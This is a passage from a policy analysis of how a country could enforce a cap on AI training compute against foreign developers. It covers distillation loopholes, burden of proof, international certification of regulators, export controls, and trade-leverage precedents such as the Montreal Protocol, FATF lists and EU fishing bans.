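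A company can make distillation easier to detect by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in its model's answers. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) detected 79 percent of distilled models with one watermark setting and 45 percent with another, while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other models. At that rate, testing all two million models on Hugging Face would produce about 2,000 false accusations, so a regulator should test only those it has some reason to suspect.

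Watermarks help a company catch a rival that copies its model, but D has no reason to watermark M's answers, since that would help A catch D. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes a detection method that needs no watermark and made no errors in a small test. However, the method requires access to the suspected teacher model, so A can't use it if D keeps M secret.

### Models trained on M's answers

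Suppose D uses M only inside the company and sells a smaller model, N. N has 100 billion weights, and D trains it on 5 trillion tokens of M's answers:

- training N takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- writing the answers takes 2 × 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is about a fortieth of A's limit. If A looks only at N's own run, D can declare the total truthfully, let auditors check every log of N's training, and sell N in A. The European Commission would count both items but not the 3 × 10^27 FLOP D used to train M, because its guidelines exclude compute used to train a teacher model. They also exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so if D published M's answers before using them, N's official total would fall to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

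A's rule covers N because M's training run contributed to it. The difficulty is deciding how far "contributed" should extend. A could choose any of these definitions:

| What A counts as a contribution | A copy of M with further training | N, trained on M's answers | J's model, trained on documents that a larger model selected | A model trained on web pages that happen to include M's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
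| Weights only | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Weights, and answers obtained for training | Refused | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| Any deliberate use of the larger model | Refused | Refused | Refused | Admitted |
| Any use at all | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The broadest definition would eventually exclude almost every new model, including those of A's own developers, because people would post M's answers online and some would end up in everyone's training data. The narrowest definition would make N legal and give D an easy way to avoid the limit.

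A could also limit how many generations of models the rule covers or exempt small amounts of training data, but D could plan around either limit. If the rule covered only models trained directly on M's answers, D could train an intermediate model on them and then train N on that model's answers. If the rule ignored answers that made up less than 1 percent of the training data, a developer training on 250 trillion tokens could include nearly 2.5 trillion from M, about half as many as N needed.

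The second definition seems the most workable. It sets no limit on generations but requires that the developer knew, or should have known, where the answers came from. D always knows this about its own models. A start-up that buys a dataset would have to ask the seller, but would not have to investigate every web page. The drawback is that A would have to admit J's model, which A's current wording excludes. A rule against selecting documents with a larger model would depend almost entirely on developers' own records, so it would mainly catch developers who kept honest records.

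### Who has to prove what

Suppose 100 foreign developers each want to sell a model in A. Two of the models come from barred training runs. The other 98 developers complied, but 30 of them kept poor records. If A has to prove each violation and an insider exposes one of the two, A refuses that model and wrongly admits the other. If the developers have to prove compliance, A can refuse both violators' models, unless the violators forge good records, but it also refuses the 30 compliant developers with poor records.

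A provider that contests the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk also bears the burden of proof, but it can rely on test results. D's task in A is harder because D has to show that something did not happen anywhere in its operations.

A regulator could reduce wrongful refusals of market access by dividing the burden of proof. It would first have to show that a developer had enough chips for a prohibited training run, or had built on a model from a company that did. The developer would then have to account for how it used its chip time. A small company with too few chips would not have to prove anything if it had not used another company's model weights or outputs.

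D should not have to explain every hour, since logs get lost and machines break down. A could require only that the unexplained time be too short for a barred run, even with the chips at full speed. For D's 700,000 chips, the allowance would be

10^27 ÷ (700,000 × 10^15) ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 16 days of the whole site's time over the period when D could have trained M. The auditor could check the register in B and send A only the result, so D would not have to give a foreign government a list of its experiments. If the auditor had to repeat some of the work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes doing so in a data centre that both sides trust.

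This arrangement still depends on D declaring all its chips. D cannot prove that it has no others, so A should have to find them, using cloud companies' records, infrared images and informants. A could make it an offence in itself not to declare a data centre. It could then withdraw M if it proved that D had used the site, without finding out what D trained there.

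## Certifying countries instead of individual models

An importing country's inspectors cannot enter a foreign developer's data centre, but the exporting country's inspectors can. The importing country could therefore check whether the exporting country regulates AI training properly and, if it does, admit its models without asking each developer for proof. Lawyers and political scientists call this jurisdictional certification, because it approves a country's regulatory system as a whole. In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization to certify countries' regulation of AI.

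### The International AI Organization

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. States would still regulate their own developers. In the version that the paper sketches, a certified state would need licensing rules for:

- models that take more than about 10^24 FLOP to train, with developers describing the data, hardware and training method in advance
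- companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

These licences would apply before training starts, so B's regulator could stop D's run, while A could only refuse the finished model. But the licences would not cap compute. Although M took 3,000 times as much compute as the proposed threshold, B could license the run and keep its certificate, which would let D sell M in A. To prevent this, A would have to persuade the other members to adopt its limit of 10^27 FLOP, or keep its own condition alongside certification. The paper allows for groups of like-minded countries that set stricter rules among themselves.

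Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, though they would still impose any penalties themselves. Countries with leading developers would probably use their own regulators, which would keep most technical secrets away from the IAIO's staff. D might accept this more readily than an audit by A.

Members would admit a product only if all the AI involved in it was trained in certified states. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

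### Making enforcement a requirement

If A refuses to import M, its banks and hospitals lose a useful model. A would prefer that other countries refuse M, since that would put pressure on B while A keeps using the model. If every country reasons this way, none of them enforces the rule.

Trager and colleagues suggest making restrictions on importing uncertified AI a requirement for certification. If a member country kept importing uncertified AI, it would lose its own certificate, and the other members would have to refuse its AI products.

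Suppose ten states have joined, including A, and enforcing the rules costs A $20 billion a year in worse or more expensive products. A's companies sell $30 billion a year of AI products to one large member and $2 billion to each of the other eight. (These figures are invented, and count a lost sale as a full loss.) If enforcement is voluntary, A saves $20 billion by doing nothing. If market access requires enforcement, A would lose $46 billion in sales by doing nothing, so it enforces the rules.

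Now suppose the large member leaves and stops checking certificates. A can then sell there without a certificate, so it would lose only $16 billion of sales by leaving too. Staying would cost at least $20 billion, and probably more, because A would also have to refuse the large country's models. A leaves, which gives the remaining members even less reason to stay.

The paper warns that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that ends in voluntary enforcement or no agreement at all. It also expects a mandatory version to need more political will at the start, but notes that the same requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

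### Aviation safety ratings

The United States already certifies countries in aviation. When a foreign airline wants to fly to the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether the airline's home regulator meets the standards of the UN's civil aviation agency. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates the country's ability to supervise airlines, not the airlines themselves. Category 1 means the country meets the standards, and Category 2 means it does not.

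A poor rating mainly prevents a country's airlines from expanding their services to the United States. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, the country's airlines could continue existing services but not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA freezes services at their current level once it notifies a country's regulator of safety concerns that call for a reassessment, without waiting for the result.

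The FAA's first assessments found problems at two-thirds of the regulators it examined. By 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA cites as broad evidence that the programme works. The improvement is probably real, but the figure overstates it because, since 2013, the FAA has removed countries from the list if they have no air links with the United States and little contact with the agency. A country that failed and gave up would eventually disappear from the statistics.

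A could copy this system without waiting for an IAIO, but it would have fewer ways to notice mistakes. The FAA can inspect a foreign aircraft when it lands, and a crash may expose a weak regulator. If B's regulator missed a barred run, M could still work well and give A no reason to suspect anything.

### The Financial Action Task Force lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also assesses countries. Its "grey list" contains countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses by a deadline, according to the FATF's *grey list* (2026). A separate list names high-risk countries. On 30 October 2026, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). The FATF still called for countermeasures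 against Iran and North Korea, but asked only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

The FATF relies on governments and banks to act on its lists, since it doesn't block payments itself. The US Treasury's financial crime agency, for example, tells American banks to take the lists into account. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that countries adopted the rules than that crime fell.

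An IAIO could use similar grades. If B's regulator had too few inspectors, A could ask D for individual proof while B hired more, and refuse all models from B only if B's government stopped cooperating. This would be less disruptive than excluding every developer in B at once, and the IAIO might be more willing to criticize a country if the immediate penalty were small.

### The ozone treaty's unused rule

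The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) went further than aviation or banking rules because it required members to restrict trade with non-members. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from non-members in 1990, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. Members then listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers, and generally had to ban imports of those from non-members too.

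A country could avoid the bans without joining if the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it. An IAIO could offer the same exemption to a state that refused to join for political reasons but regulated its developers well.

Article 4 also required the members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Such a ban would have been a process condition. In 1993 the members decided against it in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, calling it "not feasible" at that stage, and asked their expert panel to keep reviewing the question.

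The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains why. Laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense, and could find none in electronics cleaned with CFCs. They would also have had to test a very wide range of products, from electronics to frozen food. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

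The proposed rule for AI is similar because it covers both AI models and products whose makers used AI. A drug designed with M's help contains no trace of M, just as a circuit board contains no trace of the solvent used in making it. Customs officers would therefore have to rely on suppliers' certificates, as the ozone treaty's members would have had to do.

Even so, the unused rule may have encouraged countries to join the treaty. South Korea was making more of its own CFCs and could probably have met its own needs. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and a ban would have threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, a year before the members dropped the idea. The OECD counts this as perhaps the most important case of a country joining under pressure from the trade rules. Brack, who studied those rules, also concludes that they helped significantly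 to attract members.

Developing countries had reasons to join besides trade. They got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 the members offered to pay their additional costs. India and China had made clear that they would not join without enough financial help. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. After they joined, other countries had far fewer trading partners outside the treaty. An IAIO might likewise have to offer B something, such as access to other members' models, if B is large enough to do without the members' markets.

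### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. The moratorium act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a set of AI laws. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

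The required laws cover much more than safety. They would require government approval of AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public, prevent job losses, protect electricity customers and let communities reject data centres. Because the bill sets no compute limit, B could enact every law on the list and still allow training runs of any size. B could also adopt A's limit of 10^27 FLOP and fail the test because its data centres did not create union jobs.

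The timing is also odd, because the export ban would start as soon as the bill became law, when the United States would have only the moratorium and not the laws it demanded of others. A country that copied the moratorium exactly would not qualify for American chips. If Congress wanted other countries to follow its example, it could accept an equivalent moratorium until its own laws were ready.

Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* shows no progress in the Senate since the bill's introduction, and Modern Action lists a House version in committee. Winning the Trump administration's support for the export ban would also be difficult. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* says the administration supports chip controls tied directly to national security but opposes broader limits.

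Two other American bills would use access to hardware in different ways. One, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make chips. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says that allies would have 150 days to match American export controls aimed at China or face similar restrictions. Like mandatory enforcement in the IAIO, this would punish a country for continuing to trade with the targeted country, but the test is whether the trading country shares America's export policy, not whether it regulates AI well.

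The AI OVERWATCH Act would make exceptions for individual companies. According to 3DTested's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, trusted American firms could operate restricted chips abroad without certain licences if they kept ownership and control, stayed out of countries of concern and passed security checks and audits. Such an exception might be useful to A because its cloud companies could serve hospitals in B while refusing to host a training run above the limit.

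### Refusing models or refusing chips

| | Refusing models | Refusing chips |
|---|---|---|
| When the refusal applies | After training | Before training |
| Who can do it | Any state with customers the developer wants | The few states that control chip supplies |
| Developer with enough chips already | Loses customers | Can still train |
| Developer with no customers in A | Loses nothing | Still needs chips |
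| Main ways around it | Distillation, false records, other markets | Smuggling, renting abroad, locally made chips |

A ban on chips works best if B has few of them. At 40 percent of full speed, a nine-month run of 10^27 FLOP would need

10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 2.4 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 104,000 H100 chips.

If B started with no chips, smugglers would have to bring in about that many, or a smaller number of newer ones, before D could exceed A's limit. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that restricted chips still reach banned countries, but a few thousand would not be enough. D might find it easier to rent chips in a third country, unless the Remote Access Security Act becomes law and the US government uses it to restrict such rentals.

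But D already has 700,000 chips, which could perform about 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months, more than twice what M needed. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from M's size, they would exceed what D's site could perform in about six months, so an export ban would soon keep D from matching the largest new models. The ban would not enforce A's limit, because D could keep training models with more than 10^27 FLOP until its chips wore out.

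Unlike a chip ban, a market condition does not physically impede a training run, but A can apply it to every new model D offers, whatever hardware D owns. South Korea's choice suggests this may matter because a country can learn to make an input more easily than it can replace its foreign customers. Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than CFCs, so a chip ban might stay effective for longer, but it also gives B's government a reason to fund a domestic chip industry.

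Combining the two, as Trager and colleagues suggest, would cover more cases. But if A makes no chips itself, it would then depend on the countries that do.

### Military projects and careful companies

The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues argue that military agreements will take longer, that private companies do most of the leading work, and that civilian rules can serve as a trial. Those are good reasons to start with civilian AI. But B's defence ministry could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP, with the same risk of an accident as D's run, and B would keep its certificate. If the ministry later let D sell the model, the civilian regulator could refuse to license the sale, but only after the run was over.

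Companies in uncertified countries have a different complaint. A would refuse F's modest model, as it would under an origin ban, but because B's government had failed to qualify. F could move its training to a certified country, but a small company or university might not be able to afford that. The refusal is unfair, and it also risks violating world trade law.

Letting F prove its own compliance would solve this, but it would also weaken the pressure on B's government to seek certification. Companies that want to export are the most likely to apply that pressure, and they would have less reason to do so if each could get its own exemption. The paper considers tying market access to inspections of individual companies, but warns that this would be controversial as an extraterritorial use of law and could make certification less valuable. A limited exemption still seems worthwhile for companies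 that use too little compute to come near A's limit, because they pose little of the danger that A is worried about and probably have little influence over B's policy anyway.

### Products with AI in the supply chain

The broad import rule would become harder to apply as more businesses used AI. Suppose a car contains parts from 200 suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 1 percent chance of having used an uncertified model in its design work. The chance that at least one did is

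1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

A country that banned all goods made with AI from uncertified countries would have to refuse most cars, accept promises it could not check, or ignore small amounts of AI. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar choice. They gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs, but kept the bans on the chemicals and on listed products that contained them. An international AI organization (IAIO) would do better to start with models and the services that run on them. It could add a short list of other products later if members found that developers in uncertified countries were earning most of their money through those products.

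This would reduce the pressure on B, since its carmakers and drug companies could use any model they liked. But a threat to refuse nearly everything B makes would not be very credible if A's shops depended on those goods.

### Who decides whether a country passes

A certificate worth billions of dollars in trade would attract political pressure. One country might vote against certifying another because their companies compete, or use an inspection to learn those companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues propose a board with seats for countries with and without leading AI industries, as well as for technical experts and civil society. They suggest reserving some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They also recognize that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or preventing the spread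 of nuclear weapons.

Reserved seats would help persuade the leading AI countries to join, but would also give them a say in judging themselves. The cascade problem makes this worse. In the example with ten members, the IAIO could withdraw a small country's certificate at little risk, but if it failed the large one, the whole agreement might collapse. Its officials would know this in advance, so a large country's regulator could become quite lax before they dared to fail it, even though that country's developers would probably be among the few able to do a training run above 10^27 FLOP.

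Publishing the inspectors' findings before the board votes would make a political decision easier to spot. A could also keep the right to refuse a particular model from a certified country if it had strong evidence that the model came from a barred training run. Other members might abuse the same right, but without it A would have to admit M even when B's regulator had ignored the violation.

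## Whether losing a market changes what developers do

A influences D's plans only if losing A's customers would cost D more than the barred training run would earn. This is true whether A judges models one at a time or relies on certificates.

### A simple model of leverage

D has to decide before it books the data centre. It gives up the run if

p × s × R > G,

where R is the revenue D expects from M in all its markets, s is A's share of that revenue, and p is the chance that A really applies the ban. The left side is D's expected loss. G is what D would gain from the run if there were no ban, compared with the best model it could train within A's limit.

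Suppose M would earn $68 billion in its year on sale, a model within the limit would earn $60 billion, and M would cost $2 billion more to train. Then

G = 68 − 60 − 2 = $6 billion.

The first figure is realistic for a leading developer. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion a year at that rate. The other two figures are invented.

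About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The table applies that split to D, using assumed revenue shares of 15 percent for the EU and 1 percent for a small state.

| Who applies the ban | Share of revenue (s) | Expected loss if p = 0.5 | Expected loss if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
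| A small state | 1% | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| The EU | 15% | $5.1 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Every country except the US | 33% | $11.2 billion | $20.2 billion |
| The US alone | 67% | $22.8 billion | $41.0 billion |

A small state cannot stop the run by threatening a ban, even if D is sure the state will apply it. The EU can, but only if D thinks the ban is more than about 59 percent likely. D might doubt that, since the EU suspended its emissions charge on intercontinental flights and has postponed its deforestation rules twice. A coalition of every country except the United States could stop the run even if D saw only a 50 percent chance of a ban, provided its members stayed together.

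Current revenue is an imperfect guide to what a developer fears losing. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Such a company depends on investors who expect much larger sales later. If they think A's market will grow, a ban could frighten them more than one would expect from this year's figures. But they might pay for the training run anyway if they think the largest model will win everywhere else.

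G also depends on D's competitors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's share prospectus warns that tighter rules in Western countries could let rivals in less regulated places grow faster. If D expects a rival to do a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run whatever D decides, then by staying within the limit D could lose customers in every country that has no ban.

### Selling a different model in A

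So far D has had to choose between M and A's customers. But A's condition applies to the model, so D could sell M elsewhere and train a second, smaller model for A. Suppose M costs $3 billion to train and the smaller model $1 billion. If the ban is certain, training both instead of only the smaller one earns D an extra

(1 − s) × (68 − 60) − 3 billion dollars.

This is positive unless s is more than 62.5 percent, so only the United States could make D give up the run. If D had no second model to offer, a ban that D was certain to face would be enough for any s above 6 ÷ 68, or about 9 percent.

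The ban on developers that carry out barred runs restores the lower threshold, because D could not sell the smaller model in A either. The ban is therefore a far stronger threat than the process condition, but it is much harder to defend in law.

These thresholds are correct only if each dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit. If D spends half its revenue on serving customers, the thresholds fall to 25 percent and about 6 percent. A coalition without the United States could then stop the run even if D had a second model to sell.

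D might save more than that, because computing power is scarce. Anthropic expects the availability of computing power to be the main limit on the industry (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). If D has customers waiting in other countries, it can use the chips that served A for them and lose very little. If demand is weak, D is in trouble because it still has to pay for the chips. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts Anthropic's payments due in the year after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, about the same as its annualized third-quarter revenue.

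A can threaten most of D's sales there without reaching every user. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Large companies like these are the easiest users for A to regulate. A country that is home to one of the five would have more leverage than its size suggests, unless that customer moved its work abroad.

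### Chinese audits and the threat of delisting

The United States once used a similar threat to gain access to records that a foreign government had withheld. Under a 2002 law, a US oversight board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, including audit firms abroad. China refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade, citing state secrets and sovereignty.

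In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row because of a foreign government's position. In December 2021 the board determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. More than 250 Chinese companies had shares listed in the United States, and Congress was considering a bill to cut the three years to two.

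In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must lead foreign regulators' audit inspections. That August China and the United States signed an agreement that let American inspectors choose which audits to examine, see the complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and examined eight audits by two firms. In seven of them, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In December 2022 the US audit board withdrew its determination that it could not fully inspect Chinese audit firms, before the trading ban had applied to any company.

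There is no comparison group, but China changed a long-standing policy within months of a specific, dated threat, so the threat very probably mattered. The Act left the regulator little discretion, so the threat was almost certain to be carried out if China did not comply. The companies also had few equally good places to raise money, although Hong Kong was a partial substitute.

China could meet the American demand fairly easily, because its companies had to let inspectors read their auditors' files but did not have to change how they did business. Even so, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Some of the records that China most wanted to protect may therefore have left the inspection system before the inspectors arrived.

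State A could reasonably hope for the same kind of concession over data-centre logs, but persuading D to cancel a profitable run would be harder. A state with a major stock exchange could also make compute audits a condition of listing, which would affect developers that need a lot of capital. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and applied in October to list on Nasdaq, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Few countries have an exchange where a company could raise money on that scale.

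### Carbon prices and fishing warnings

Several governments have adopted or extended carbon prices since the EU proposed its carbon charge on imports in July 2021. India adopted a carbon trading scheme in 2023. China extended its scheme, which covered power stations, to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025, and Turkey passed a climate law creating a carbon market in July 2025.

The EU's influence is clearest in Turkey, which sells about two-fifths of its exports to the EU and whose government openly cited the EU's carbon border charge as a reason to act. It is less clear in China, which had started regional carbon markets in 2013 and opened its national one the same week the EU published its proposal. China also sells most of its steel at home. Comparing policies before and after 2021 cannot separate the effect of the EU's charge from that of these governments' other reasons for acting.

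Carbon prices abroad may also be too low to change much. Chinese allowances traded at roughly a tenth of the EU price in 2025, and China gives most of them away. A government can introduce a modest carbon price to satisfy foreign buyers without closing any steel plants.

The EU also gives these governments an incentive that A would not give B. Importers can deduct a carbon price paid abroad from what they owe the EU, so the carbon price Turkey charges its own steelmakers goes to Turkey's treasury instead of the EU. If B adopted a compute limit, it would gain only continued access to A's market.

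The EU's rules on illegal fishing use a threat more like A's. Since 2010 the European Commission has been able to give a formal warning, known as a yellow card, to a country that fails to control its fishing fleet or its trade in illegally caught fish. If the country does not improve, the EU can issue a red card and ban imports of fish caught by that country's vessels.

Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, received a yellow card in April 2015. It replaced its fisheries law within months, required larger boats to carry satellite trackers and set up centres to check boats entering and leaving port. The Commission lifted the warning in January 2019. South Korea also tightened its law and fitted trackers after a warning in 2013, which the EU lifted in 2015.

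Cambodia responded differently. The EU banned its fish in March 2014, and the ban was still in force more than ten years later. Cambodia sold very little fish to Europe, so s in the inequality was close to zero.

Officials could observe new laws and satellite trackers much more easily than the amount of illegal fishing, so the lifted warnings are better evidence of government reform than of recovering fish stocks. These lifted warnings still suggest that a graduated threat can change a foreign government's policy if its exporters depend on the market. B's government would be under less pressure if D were its only large exporter of AI, although D might then have more political influence than any single fishing company.

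### Clean goods for the strict market

Producers have often met a strict country's rule without changing the rest of their business. After the Uyghur Act took effect, some of the largest solar manufacturers set up separate supply chains for the United States. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) found that these companies bought polysilicon from outside Xinjiang for panels for the American market but continued to use Xinjiang material in panels for other countries.

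California's pork rule had a similar result. In 2021 the chief executive of Tyson Foods told investors that the rule affected only about 4 percent of the company's production and that Tyson could run several programmes at once. A meat company can supply California from some farms and leave the others as they are.

Soya farming in Brazil shows how much the buyers' combined share matters. In 2006, after pressure from campaigners and European customers, the main traders agreed not to buy soya grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. They handled about 90 percent of the region's crop, so farmers had few other buyers. Gibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, used satellite images to track the spread of soya fields. In the two years before the agreement, nearly 30 percent of the expansion in the Amazon was on newly deforested land. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent.

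The agreement did not cover the Cerrado, a savanna region to the south and east. There, between 11 and 23 percent of each year's soya expansion continued to replace natural vegetation. Brazil also tightened its forest laws in the Amazon during those years, so the traders' agreement was not the only cause of the difference.

D can separate its markets even more easily than a soya trader, because it needs one more training run, which A's law allows, rather than land, factories or farms for each market.

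### The Brussels effect and AI

Companies do not always divide their markets, however. Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect tries to explain when they apply EU rules everywhere. She gives five conditions:

- The EU's market is too large for companies to abandon.
- EU institutions have the expertise and power to enforce the rule.
- The EU's rule is stricter than those of other countries.
- The rule applies to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers.
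- Serving Europe separately costs more than following the rule everywhere.

Casolari and Gatti (2022), in *The Application of EU Law Beyond Its Borders*, distinguish between companies following EU standards when they produce for other markets and foreign governments copying those standards into their own laws. Bradford calls the first effect de facto and the second de jure.

A compute limit would meet the fourth condition, since customers in A stay where they are when D moves its training run. The fifth condition is harder to meet. If A accounts for 15 percent of D's revenue, the share assumed for the EU, training only the smaller model would save D $3 billion but lose it $6.8 billion of sales in other markets. The calculation is different for a safety test or a written risk assessment, because a developer that has done one for Europe can use it everywhere at almost no extra cost.

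In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected at least parts of the Act to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely among large American technology companies selling what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They also argued that companies would find it harder to maintain two versions of a system if the differences had to begin early in development.

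Events have only partly tested this. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so there has been little time to see their effect. The rules for general-purpose models produced results sooner. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice, including its commitments on managing severe risks. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

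The signatories' safety policies generally cover the models they sell worldwide, which is consistent with a de facto effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies in 2023, before the Act was final, so the EU may have made existing practice more uniform without causing it.

There is also some evidence of a de jure effect. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets extra duties for "high-impact" systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, both of which resemble European rules. However, neither the AI Act nor South Korea's law caps training compute, so there is no example yet of such a cap spreading through trade.

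### Products withheld from the EU

Developers have sometimes stayed out of the EU for a while instead of adapting to its rules at once.

| Product | What happened | Stated or apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked it in Italy for four weeks | An order from Italy's data protection authority |
| Google Bard, 2023 | It reached the EU two months after about 180 other countries and territories | The Irish regulator wanted more information about privacy |
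| Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | It reached the EU five months after the US | Apple cited EU competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2024–25 | It reached the EU almost three months after the US | OpenAI named no particular law |

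The companies' explanations are not always complete. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for its delay, but its software also lacked most European languages at first. A company that wants weaker rules has a motive to blame them for a delay that would have happened anyway. Developers also release products in stages for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

The Italian case is the closest to A's ban, because a regulator actually took away a market. OpenAI returned after explaining its use of data more clearly, adding an age check and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training. It did not have to retrain the model. These changes required little of OpenAI, and D would surely do as much to keep A's customers.

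Meta's decision about Llama was more like D's choice. Meta had already trained the models and released them in the rest of the world, and it gave up having European companies use them directly. Since the weights were free, Meta had little revenue to lose.

The EU did affect some of Meta's training, through its control over Europeans' data rather than over access to its market. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta did not begin until May 2025. A government that controls an input to training, such as chips or data, can act before the training run starts. A has no such control if D can train M without data from A.

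In all these cases, the companies delayed a release, changed a service or left out some data. None is known to have cancelled a large training run to keep its European customers.

### American trade threats

The chance that A applies its ban also depends on how B's government might retaliate. If B is the United States, it could threaten products unrelated to AI.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules aimed at American technology companies. In August he threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept such measures. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies, including SAP, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change how it enforced its digital rules.

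Canada gave way to this kind of pressure over its digital services tax. American companies would have owed about $2 billion in the first payment, due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. The EU has kept its digital laws and continued to fine American companies, including Google, which it fined €2.95 billion in September 2025.

Retaliation can easily cost more than the market at issue is worth. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, an extra 10 percent tariff would come to €53 billion a year, about five times D's assumed European revenue. American importers would pay part of that, but EU exporters would also lose sales.

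The tariff threat has become somewhat harder to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Other trade laws still allow tariffs, generally after an investigation, so A would probably have more warning.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

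B can also withhold the models that A's companies already use. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026), and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

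Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order did not forbid Americans to use them, but a company selling over the internet cannot readily check each user's nationality. A rule about foreigners therefore also cut off customers at home, a sort of Brussels effect in reverse. A's condition would be easier to apply to one market alone, since D usually knows which country a business customer is in.

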